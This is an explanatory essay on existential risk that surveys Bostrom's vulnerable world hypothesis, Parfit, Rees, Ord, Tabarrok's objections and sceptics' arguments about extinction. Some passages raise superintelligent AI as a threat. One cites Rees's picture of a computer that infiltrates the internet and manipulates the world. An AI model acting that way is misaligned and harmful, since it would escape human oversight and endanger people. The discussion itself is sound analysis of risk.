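# Existential risk from genetics, AI and particle physics: is the present an unusually dangerous time?

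## What the claim says and where it came from

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Existential risk is the chance of one over a stated period, such as the next hundred years. Since the first atomic bomb, and more insistently since about 2000, some scientists and philosophers have argued that this risk is far higher now than ever before. They blame new technology, above all genetic engineering, AI that might outthink people, and experiments in fundamental physics. Other writers think the danger is exaggerated. Others accept that it is real but expect further technological growth to remove it.

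### Existential and global catastrophe

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and reserves "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. Under this definition, a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years do not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from either. A disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible is a global catastrophe. A disaster can be existential without causing extinction. Bostrom would count a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never rebuild, perhaps because their ancestors had already burned the easily mined coal and oil.

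Why draw the line there, when a war that killed billions would be horrible by any standard? The best-known answer is older than the term. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people;
3. a nuclear war that kills all of them.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", even though the second kills only one more person in every hundred. He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so a war that kills everyone may destroy nearly all of the history that humans would have had.

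Parfit thought that people with different moral views could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness. People who care little about total happiness might care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in all of these may come in future centuries. Someone who gives little weight to people not yet born, or to achievements not yet made, has less reason to agree. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom's definition for setting a needlessly high threshold, which puts mass suffering on a planetary scale in a lesser category.

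### Base rates, and how a yearly risk becomes a risk per century

A probability of catastrophe means little without a time period, because any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to near certainty over a long enough time. Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no end date, so his figure is not directly comparable to a forecast for 2100.

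Where there is a historical record, an estimate usually starts from a base rate, meaning how often the event has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and the choice of class can change the estimate a lot. For asteroids, Bostrom cited an estimate that a body at least 1 km across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, but he thought it would probably take a body of 3 to 10 km to wipe out humanity. *The world in 2050 and beyond* (Rees, 2014), by the cosmologist Martin Rees, puts collisions with bodies a few kilometres across at about one every ten million years. Using this class instead of the 1 km one cuts the base rate twentyfold. Rees thinks asteroids are one of the few threats that anyone can quantify. Nobody has a record of planets that built superintelligent machines, so a forecaster has to use a looser reference class or rely on judgement.

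The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. To turn a yearly rate into a rate per century, start from survival. Humanity gets through a century only by getting through each of its hundred years, so if the yearly risk is *p* and stays the same throughout,

chance of catastrophe in a century = 1 − (1 − *p*)^100

If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving a century is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 0.99, so the risk per century is about 1%. Multiplying the yearly risk by a hundred gives nearly the same answer when the risk is small, but gives too high a figure when it is large. For example, a yearly risk of 1 in 100 comes to 63% over a century, while simple multiplication would give 100%.

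| Yearly risk | Risk over 100 years | Risk over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A risk of one in six per century equals roughly 1 in 550 a year if the annual risk is constant, and much of the dispute is about whether it is.

### Four claims in one

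Someone who calls the present unusually dangerous may mean any of the following, or all of them at once:

- Existential risk is higher than it was for our ancestors.
- Existential risk is high in absolute terms.
- New technology is the cause.
- The danger will pass, and if humanity survives it the risk will become very low.

The claim that risk has risen is the easiest to defend. Rees points out that earthquakes, volcanoes and asteroids threaten us each year as much as they threatened the Neanderthals. Human-made risks add to these, so the total has risen unless technology has reduced natural risk by as much as it has added new risk. Rees does expect people to be able to deflect asteroids within this century. But risk could have risen several-fold and still be low. If nature alone posed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century and technology had brought the total to 1 in 1,000, humanity would be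 in ten times as much danger as its ancestors.

English villages kept functioning in the fourteenth century when the Black Death killed half their people. Rees suggests that a modern society could start to break down once its hospitals overflowed, which would happen while the fatality rate was still a fraction of one percent. On his account, the danger comes partly from how tightly people now depend on one another, so a pathogen as old as plague could cause such a breakdown without any new weapon or organism.

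Whether the danger will pass is a separate question. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, distinguishes pessimism about this century, which it sets at a 20% risk for the sake of argument, from the "time of perils hypothesis" that risk will stay high for some centuries and then drop to a low level. A person can hold the pessimistic view and reject the hypothesis. But if the risk stayed at 20% in every century, humanity could expect on average only four more centuries, compared with the ten million centuries in Parfit's billion years. So anyone who believes both that the danger is grave and that an immense future is at stake must also believe that the danger will end.

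Rees accepts some of these claims but not others. In *Our final hour*, Rees (2003) suggested that here and now might be the most crucial place and time since the big bang. He thinks that risk has risen, mainly because of technology. His best-known estimate, as quoted in Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, gives odds "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation" will last out the century. He explained in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war and thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out, so the number is not an estimate of existential risk. He also told Vision that he was open-minded about whether things would improve over the next hundred years, and he makes no firm prediction about when the danger will end. The publisher's description of his book nevertheless applies the 50-50 odds to "our species", which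 is a different and much more alarming claim.

### From the atomic bomb to *The Precipice*

The idea that humanity could end, with nothing to follow, is fairly recent. In the Hear This Idea interview *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the historian of ideas argues that Western thinkers long assumed that whatever matters in the world could not be lost from it. A religious apocalypse fit this assumption because it brings a judgement and usually an afterlife. Naturalists later learned from fossils that whole species disappear, and the mathematics of probability let people reason about events that had never happened. In 1902 H. G. Wells told an audience at the Royal Institution in London, in a lecture that Rees quotes, that nothing guaranteed humanity against a sudden end. Most of his examples were natural: pestilence, poison from a comet, vapours from inside the Earth. Only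 the last, "some drug or wrecking madness in the mind of man", had to do with people.

Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first existential risk that humans made. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom includes the test because there was some doubt at the time, and a decision has to rest on what people know when they make it. He regards the American and Soviet arsenals that followed as a much greater risk. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began to print a Doomsday Clock on its cover, and its editors set the hands closer to midnight when they judged the nuclear danger to be greater. When Parfit wrote in 1984 that "we now could" destroy mankind, he had nuclear war in mind.

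The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), which imagines a sequence of events that many planets might go through. Intelligent creatures evolve, discover that nature has laws, and very quickly build devices that can alter their world. Some civilisations then set limits on what they will do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. In this account, the danger is temporary and civilisations survive it through restraint. The passage is weak evidence for the claim, because Sagan could draw on only one planet, which has not finished the sequence, and he said only that the progression "might be" familiar elsewhere.

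Six years later, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) moved the worry from governments' arsenals to laboratories and companies. Joy, a computer engineer who was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was anxious about his own trade. He wrote about genetics, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics. He argued that the weapons of the twentieth century had needed rare materials, secret information or large installations, and had mostly come from government programmes. Companies were developing the new technologies for commercial uses, and knowledge alone might soon be enough to misuse them. Self-replication troubled him most, because one robot or organism could become many, while a bomb goes off only once. He knew the problem from computing, where runaway copying could at worst take down a network, but in these newer fields the damage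 would be physical.

After Joy's magazine essay, a 2002 paper by Bostrom gave the subject a vocabulary and ranked eleven sudden ways that intelligent life on Earth could end. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) fourth, a genetically engineered organism fifth and physics disasters eighth, ahead of an asteroid or comet. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and did not claim it was precise. He was more confident that the greatest risks over the next century or two come from human activity.

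Rees reached a wider public the following year. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article that appeared just before his book, he pictured a world with millions of fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, where one person's mistake could kill everybody. But he wrote that such a world might be too unstable to come about, because long before then millions of people could cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and society might corrode under the repeated shocks. That reasoning helps to explain why his 50-50 odds concern civilisation.

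Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is the most influential recent statement of the case. Ord, a philosopher, defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, a shorter version of Bostrom's wording. He puts the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, almost all of it from human-made causes. In his table of estimates, which Hear This Idea reproduces, the largest named risks are artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. The table doesn't list nanotechnology or particle physics separately.

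### Why genetics, AI and physics belong together

Joy's three technologies did not include particle physics. It joined the list through speculations that Bostrom collected about high-energy accelerators, which smash particles together. In one scenario, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a collision creates a bubble of more stable space that expands at the speed of light and destroys all matter in its path. In another, a collision creates a tiny black hole that sinks to the centre of the Earth and consumes the planet from inside.

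In these stories, as with an engineered virus or a rogue machine, a few people start a process that then spreads without their help. A virus copies itself in each person it infects. In his 2014 lecture, Rees imagined a computer with a mind of its own that infiltrates the internet and manipulates the rest of the world from there. The size of such a disaster no longer depends on the resources of whoever began it, unlike in nuclear war, where somebody has to build and launch every warhead.

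The similarity between these fields is limited. Viruses certainly spread, but Bostrom's physics disasters, by his own account, seem impossible on the best current theories. He kept them on the list mainly because physicists keep discovering things they did not expect. The "small group" also differs from case to case. Joy and Rees feared an embittered loner with a laboratory or a computer, whereas particle accelerators are run by large institutions, whose scientists and officials would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone else.

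### Three positions

Bostrom, Joy and Ord hold that the present is dangerous enough to make extinction, or something equally final, a serious possibility. Rees largely agrees with them about the causes but differs considerably about the likely outcome.

Others say the danger is exaggerated, though not necessarily imaginary. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid (2001) agreed that self-replicating technologies pose a profound challenge. But they objected to the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy, which makes a threat seem ever larger by ignoring how society would respond. The Independent's review of Rees, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called his odds pretty much guesswork. Among Rees's reviewers, Tickell had more faith than Rees did in human ingenuity and good sense, at least once people recognise a problem.

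A third group expects growth to end the danger. In a 2022 comment quoted in EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman thinks it quite likely that existential risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives that long. He argues that wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation would stop dangerous germs, and settlements in space would keep any local disaster from reaching everyone. Shulman could accept nearly all of Joy's fears about the present and still want the technology. He relies much more on what civilisations could build than Sagan, whose surviving civilisations limited what they did, though Shulman also lists treaties against weapons of mass destruction, enforced by AI police.

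## The case that new technology has made the present dangerous

Sagan, Rees, Bostrom and Ord give overlapping reasons for thinking that humanity is in unusual danger. Together, their reasons make up an argument with five premises:

1. Natural risk is low. Humanity has lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for about 300,000 years, which would be surprising if they were likely to kill everyone in any given century.
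2. New capabilities carry risks that this record of survival does not cover. Our ancestors never lived alongside engineered viruses or superintelligent machines.
3. Destructive power is growing faster than the means of managing it, such as laws, treaties, physical defences and good judgement.
4. More people can use that power each decade.
5. Some failures teach nothing, because nobody survives them.

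The conclusion is that existential risk is much higher now than it was for most of history, and that technology is the cause.

Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He attributes almost all of that risk to human activity, so his estimate implies that this period is unusually dangerous only if natural risk is low. Rees worries most about the number of people who can do great harm. Bostrom's main concern is that our survival so far is little evidence that future inventions will be safe.

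Sagan relied most on the gap between power and the ability to manage it, but he did not think the gap was always fatal. He thought civilisations could survive through restraint. Nielsen (2023) quotes a 1978 passage in which Sagan discussed people who see no aliens and infer that advanced civilisations are rare, perhaps because they all destroy themselves. Sagan called such despair "quite premature".

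Rees's worry has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that everyone who is able to release a deadly virus has one chance in a million of doing so in a given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 0.1% a year. If a million people have it, the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is over 99.99%. The danger grows even though nobody has become more malicious. (The sum assumes that people decide independently and that whoever tries will succeed. Both assumptions push the answer up.)

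### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) contains the most developed version of the argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions. Grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed, and *How vulnerable is the world?*, by Bostrom and van der Merwe, adds that their net effect is hard to estimate. A black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom counts ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies, so these could be black balls too. He attributes the fact that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball to luck, and humanity cannot undo an invention once it is made.

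To illustrate a black ball, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

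Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he and Einstein convinced President Roosevelt of the danger, as they did in reality, and Roosevelt banned nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories, the students and professors who had lost their field would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments would try to confiscate all glass and batteries, using informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions.

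In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity. In his pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another one. The survivors' descendants remember how to build the weapons, so the wars can start again as soon as they relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

Bostrom argues that a society organised like ours would have had no good response if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. They turned out to be hard to make, but nobody knew that in 1933. His story is not evidence that any such technology exists.

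The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. Well-run countries still have murders.
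- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary as widely as they do now. Many people act for money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's account also gives a more definite meaning to the old complaint that humanity's power has outrun its wisdom. He argues that humanity lacks the ability to stop the worst individuals and to get states to keep agreements, and it could lack both abilities even if nearly everyone were sensible.

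He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Today, 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. World GDP fell by at most 15% in the Great Depression and largely recovered within a few years.

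Bostrom deliberately set the bar far below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic measures. He thinks that even people who are very suspicious of government surveillance would accept a lot more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He calls the hypothesis an open question, and thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

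### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how the disaster comes about.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker |
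| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | Global warming far worse than the real kind |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into "strange matter" |

The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count as Type 1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

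Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual" of would-be destroyers, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He estimates that making people nicer, even enough to halve that number, might cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one such person or thousands. Figures like these could arise if the number required were equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be destroyers moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of the range if it spans three powers and a twentieth if it spans six.

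The example for Type 2a comes from the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because neither could find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through fairly well. Both sides would have known this, and their fear of each other could have started a war that neither wanted. Bostrom sees a similar incentive in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

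For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the world warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause that, and none would have much reason to stop. He also imagines an act that saves each person a small percentage of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half the world, judging partly by how little most people give to global charity.

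Type 0 is harder to illustrate, because Bostrom requires the cause to be bad luck rather than rivalry. The fear in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere does not quite qualify. If calculations had shown a 1% chance of ignition, the Americans might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, which would make it Type 2a. Bostrom therefore uses the physics experiment, although analysis gives it a negligible chance of going wrong. He worries more that the analysis could be flawed, as it was before the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

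Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He supports slowing the dangerous technologies while speeding up the protective ones, which he calls "differential technological development", but expects this to give only partial protection. He thinks general protection requires policing that catches nearly everyone planning mass destruction before they act, and a global authority that can stop states from using or tolerating the worst technologies.

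In his deliberately Orwellian illustration of the policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in when it finds some. He estimates the cost at $140 per person per year, or under 1% of world GDP.

He also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious. International agreements take years or decades, but a laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain the next how anyone might use it to kill millions. The warning might come only hours or days before the first attack, too late to start building a system of protection.

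### From devastation to extinction

If 15% of humanity died, nearly 7 billion people would survive, roughly the world's population in 2010. That would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Bostrom defines an existential version of his hypothesis but uses the lower threshold instead.

The strength of the argument's premises depends on whether the threshold is extinction or devastation. The claim that natural risk is low is strongest for extinction, because our survival rules out only frequent disasters that would have left no survivors. Our survival is much weaker evidence about plagues or eruptions that kill one person in seven. Bostrom concedes in a note that it is less clear that technological risk exceeds natural risk when the threshold is devastation. The claims about technology are stronger for devastation, since it is easier to believe that a small group could kill a billion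 people than that it could kill everyone. Comparing the natural risk of extinction with the technological risk of devastation would therefore give a frightening but invalid result.

Even the "easy nukes" scenario would not cause extinction, because the wars would end once society was too broken to make bombs, with some people still alive. It could still be existential if every later civilisation rediscovered the trick and collapsed again, so that humanity never got any further, but that requires a further premise about how often civilisations would rebuild and fail. The engineered germ in Bostrom's Type 1 example kills billions, but not everyone. An argument for extinction requires a technology that can also kill people in remote and well-protected places, or a reason to think the survivors would die out. The urn analogy can't settle whether a pathogen or an AI system could do this, because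 that depends on the details of those technologies.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz 2026) questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without it, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. The animals that survived mass extinctions tended to be small, unfussy about food or able to shelter, and brain size did not reliably help. Klotz describes an "existential risk paradox", in which general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' existence. The reasoning that produced quantum physics, for example, also produced nuclear weapons. Humans took roughly 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop the bomb, and Klotz suspects that any intelligent species would create similar threats soon after becoming technological. If so, the danger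 lies in intelligence itself, and even a well-aligned AI (one that pursues the goals people want it to) would pose it too.

If Klotz is right, the present is dangerous for a deeper reason than a run of unlucky inventions. But the argument takes a lot for granted:

- It measures success by how long a lineage lasts. Klotz defends this as a neutral measure, and admits that understanding and moral reasoning may have a value that has nothing to do with persistence.
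- It generalises from one species, which has not gone extinct. Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is far too short a time to judge.
- It compares that one species with the luckiest lineages on Earth. Horseshoe crabs and sharks are whole groups of species, and countless other unintelligent species died out long ago.
- It treats human technology as already able to cause extinction. Klotz lists nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and ecological collapse as ways in which humanity could now end itself, but takes this from earlier writers and does not argue for it.

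The claim that intelligence is unique in this respect is also doubtful. Bostrom cites research on evolutionary dead ends, in which a change that helps individuals may later doom the whole population, as with social spiders that inbreed and flowering plants that switch to fertilising themselves. Klotz could reply that no spider ever endangered itself so fast or in so many ways. That may well be true, but it is a weaker claim, and it doesn't answer Bostrom's point that a billion deaths would not amount to extinction.

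### Whether defence keeps up

Bostrom's history of nuclear weapons gives mixed support to the premise that destructive power grows faster than the means of managing it. Both superpowers accepted that the threat was real, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament, and by his reckoning the world spent well over $10 trillion on these weapons. But the number of warheads fell after peaking at about 70,000 in 1986. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had the bomb, and as far as anyone knew no terrorist group had ever possessed one. Hidden submarines made a first strike less tempting, though better sensors, drones and AI may now be making it more tempting again, at least against countries with small arsenals.

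The claim that more people can use destructive power each decade does not fit nuclear weapons very well, but it does fit technologies that need only cheap materials and the right information. This is why Bostrom worries about machines that make DNA to order and would like a few closely monitored companies to run them. Environmental problems show no clear trend either. Governments solved ozone depletion with a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, but have done much worse with global warming.

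Maxwell Tabarrok accepts the urn metaphor but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) defends political liberty and fast technological progress, arguing that progress produces antidotes as well as dangers. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems could each defeat a bioterrorist without a police state. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, he argues, people should draw many balls at once, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before the danger or with it.

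Drawing several balls at once makes people safer, but the gain can be small. If an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and one antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the antidote comes first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 9% chance that both come out together, which raises the chance of being safe only from 50% to about 55%. They would have to draw a large part of the urn at once to be much safer.

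Tabarrok also argues for faster research. If an antidote normally arrives twenty years after the danger, doubling the pace of all research cuts the wait to ten years. That helps when the danger grows each year until the antidote arrives. It helps much less when somebody can use a weapon within days of its discovery, and not at all when an experiment goes wrong the first time.

Readers who commented on the essay raised a more basic objection. An antidote protects nobody until people have manufactured it and distributed it around the world. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time, though the commenter who made this point granted that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. Tabarrok answered that an antidote should by definition be cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger if both arrive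 together. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect each person, for example, the antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose. His reasoning works under that definition, but he then has to show that such an antidote exists for every black ball. He infers this mainly from how rare black balls must be, given how many inventions humanity has survived. But a great many harmless inventions could exist without any of them being the vaccine that people need.

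His other objection is that Bostrom's remedy, a world government with the power to watch everyone, would itself be an existential danger. By his account, states caused the human-made disasters that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold. He writes that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, that the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's, and that communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed more than 100 million. A government that had to stay in power to keep humanity safe would have a reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might strengthen its rivals. It would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself. Its power to solve a problem would not make it likely to do so. Existing governments could abolish wasteful farm and fuel subsidies but mostly keep them.

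Several readers thought this was unfair to Bostrom, who offers no overall judgement on surveillance or world government and warns that either could entrench a despotic regime. He claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason to favour them, which must be weighed against the objections. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but pointed to the paper's opening summary, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

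The two sides then disagreed about whether surveillance would be necessary. Tabarrok insisted that vaccines or protective equipment could be enough. One critic replied that a Type 1 black ball is by definition a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so a technology that masks and vaccines could stop would not be one. Tabarrok complained that this makes surveillance necessary by definition. Both have a point. If anyone can make a weapon and nothing can block it, somebody has to stop the attacker beforehand. But whether the urn contains such a weapon is still an open question, and it can't be settled by definition.

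Tabarrok's case against the remedy is stronger than his case against the danger. He thinks technology accounts for most existential risk, so he and Bostrom differ mainly about how to reduce it. Two commenters suggested options between these positions. One proposed strict monitoring of a few kinds of activity for a limited period, and the other pointed out that states could agree on strong global rules for particular technologies without setting up a world government. Tabarrok objected that temporary powers are safe only if people can reliably take them back. Bostrom suggests designing a surveillance system so that several independent bodies must approve any use of it, but he leaves open how likely that is to work.

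## The case that the danger is exaggerated

Tabarrok objects mainly to Bostrom's remedy. Other sceptics doubt that existential risk is anywhere near as high as Ord and Bostrom believe. Their five main arguments are largely independent.

### Killing everyone is hard

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review from Cambridge, covers only what could kill everyone and how likely that is. For humans to go extinct, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

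ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks most of the familiar threats are unlikely to cause human extinction. He cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Even in that model, about 3 billion people survive, roughly the world's population in 1960, and another team predicts much less smoke. He considers a nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly. He also knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could cause extinction. By one estimate, diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, but the survivors' descendants live there today.

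Some simple arithmetic shows how far even an appalling disease could be from causing extinction.

| Share of humanity infected | Share of the infected who die | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.5 billion |
| 99% | 99% | 160 million |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 16 million |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.6 million |

Sixteen million is more than most estimates of the world's population when farming began.

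The record for other mammals supports the same conclusion. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, Thorstad said he could name only one mammal species that a pandemic had wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island. Humans are far more numerous and widespread, they can make vaccines, and some are on nuclear submarines. But disease contributes to extinctions more often than this suggests. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that found it was a contributing factor in 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

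The main weakness of this argument is that distance protects people only from some kinds of threat, such as a disease that dies out before it reaches them. It may not protect them from an organism that persists in soil and water and also attacks crops. That risk is one reason a group of leading biologists called in 2024 for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", which would be built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. Distance also wouldn't protect people from a machine that searched for survivors or a physics accident that destroyed the planet. Forewarning can fail too, as in ÓhÉigeartaigh's "stealth" scenario, in which a germ with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anyone notices.

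Disasters can also combine. A world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid. Cities would quickly become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries. ÓhÉigeartaigh still calls extinction a very high bar, even for several of these threats together. But a disaster that left 16 million survivors could still be an existential catastrophe if they could never rebuild.

He concludes that the greatest direct risk of extinction plausibly comes from technologies nobody has developed yet. So the difficulty of killing everyone is a good reason to discount nuclear war, natural plagues and ecological damage as causes of extinction, but a much weaker reason to discount a technology whose effects nobody knows.

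### Earlier alarms did not come true

Sceptics also point to many predicted disasters that never happened. In each case, it matters whether the prediction was wrong or people listened to it and prevented the harm.

Sceptics often cite the mostly mistaken alarm in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), although it concerned population growth and not a technology. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed far fewer people than that. The alarm may deserve a little credit, since it helped win support for family planning, but crop breeders had already begun the work that raised harvests well before 1968. Birth rates also fell in countries with no population policy, as people became richer. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that research increasingly suggests the world's population will peak and start to decline this century.

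Nanotechnology, which Joy and Bostrom both feared in the early 2000s, is closer to the present dispute. According to Thorstad, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, founded the Singularity Institute to build superintelligent AI because he feared self-replicating nanobots and thought nothing else could stop them. Yudkowsky later decided that superintelligence would itself kill everyone. Thorstad considers this a poor track record.

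This is a reason to distrust these forecasters' sense of what was urgent. No precaution prevented the disaster, but nobody has built the machines, which ÓhÉigeartaigh still lists among technologies that exist only in theory, so the claim that they would be dangerous remains untested.

The ozone layer is a case where the alarm was right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage it, and governments later phased those gases out under the Montreal Protocol. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues published a simulation of a world that had carried on using them, and by 2065 it had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. (The fears about genetic engineering that led to the 1975 Asilomar conference are harder to classify.)

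A list of failed alarms discredits people who were sure of doom, but it is weak evidence against the view that a given technology has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone. Suppose there have been twenty independent warnings of extinction. The chance that all twenty would fail is about one in a million if each had a 50% chance of coming true, but 36% if each had a 5% chance. The list also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to compile it.

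Pierson pointed out that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had warned about pandemics before Covid-19. Thorstad replied that they had warned specifically about pandemics that could end humanity, and that Covid doesn't confirm that warning. He is right, but people who singled out pandemics as a neglected danger still showed better judgement than those who ignored them.

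### Wealth and knowledge make people safer

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people use knowledge and wealth to solve problems, including the ones that technology creates. By his figures, Americans became 95% less likely to die at work over the twentieth century and 99% less likely to die in a plane crash, and technology contributed to both declines.

Pinker, who made a public bet against Rees about biological disasters, doubts that lone fanatics will become as powerful as Rees fears. Sophisticated weapons usually take a team to develop, and each extra member may make a mistake or go to the police. If a plot needs ten people, rather than the one Rees assumes in his arithmetic, and each has a 10% chance of giving it away, only about 35% of such plots stay secret.

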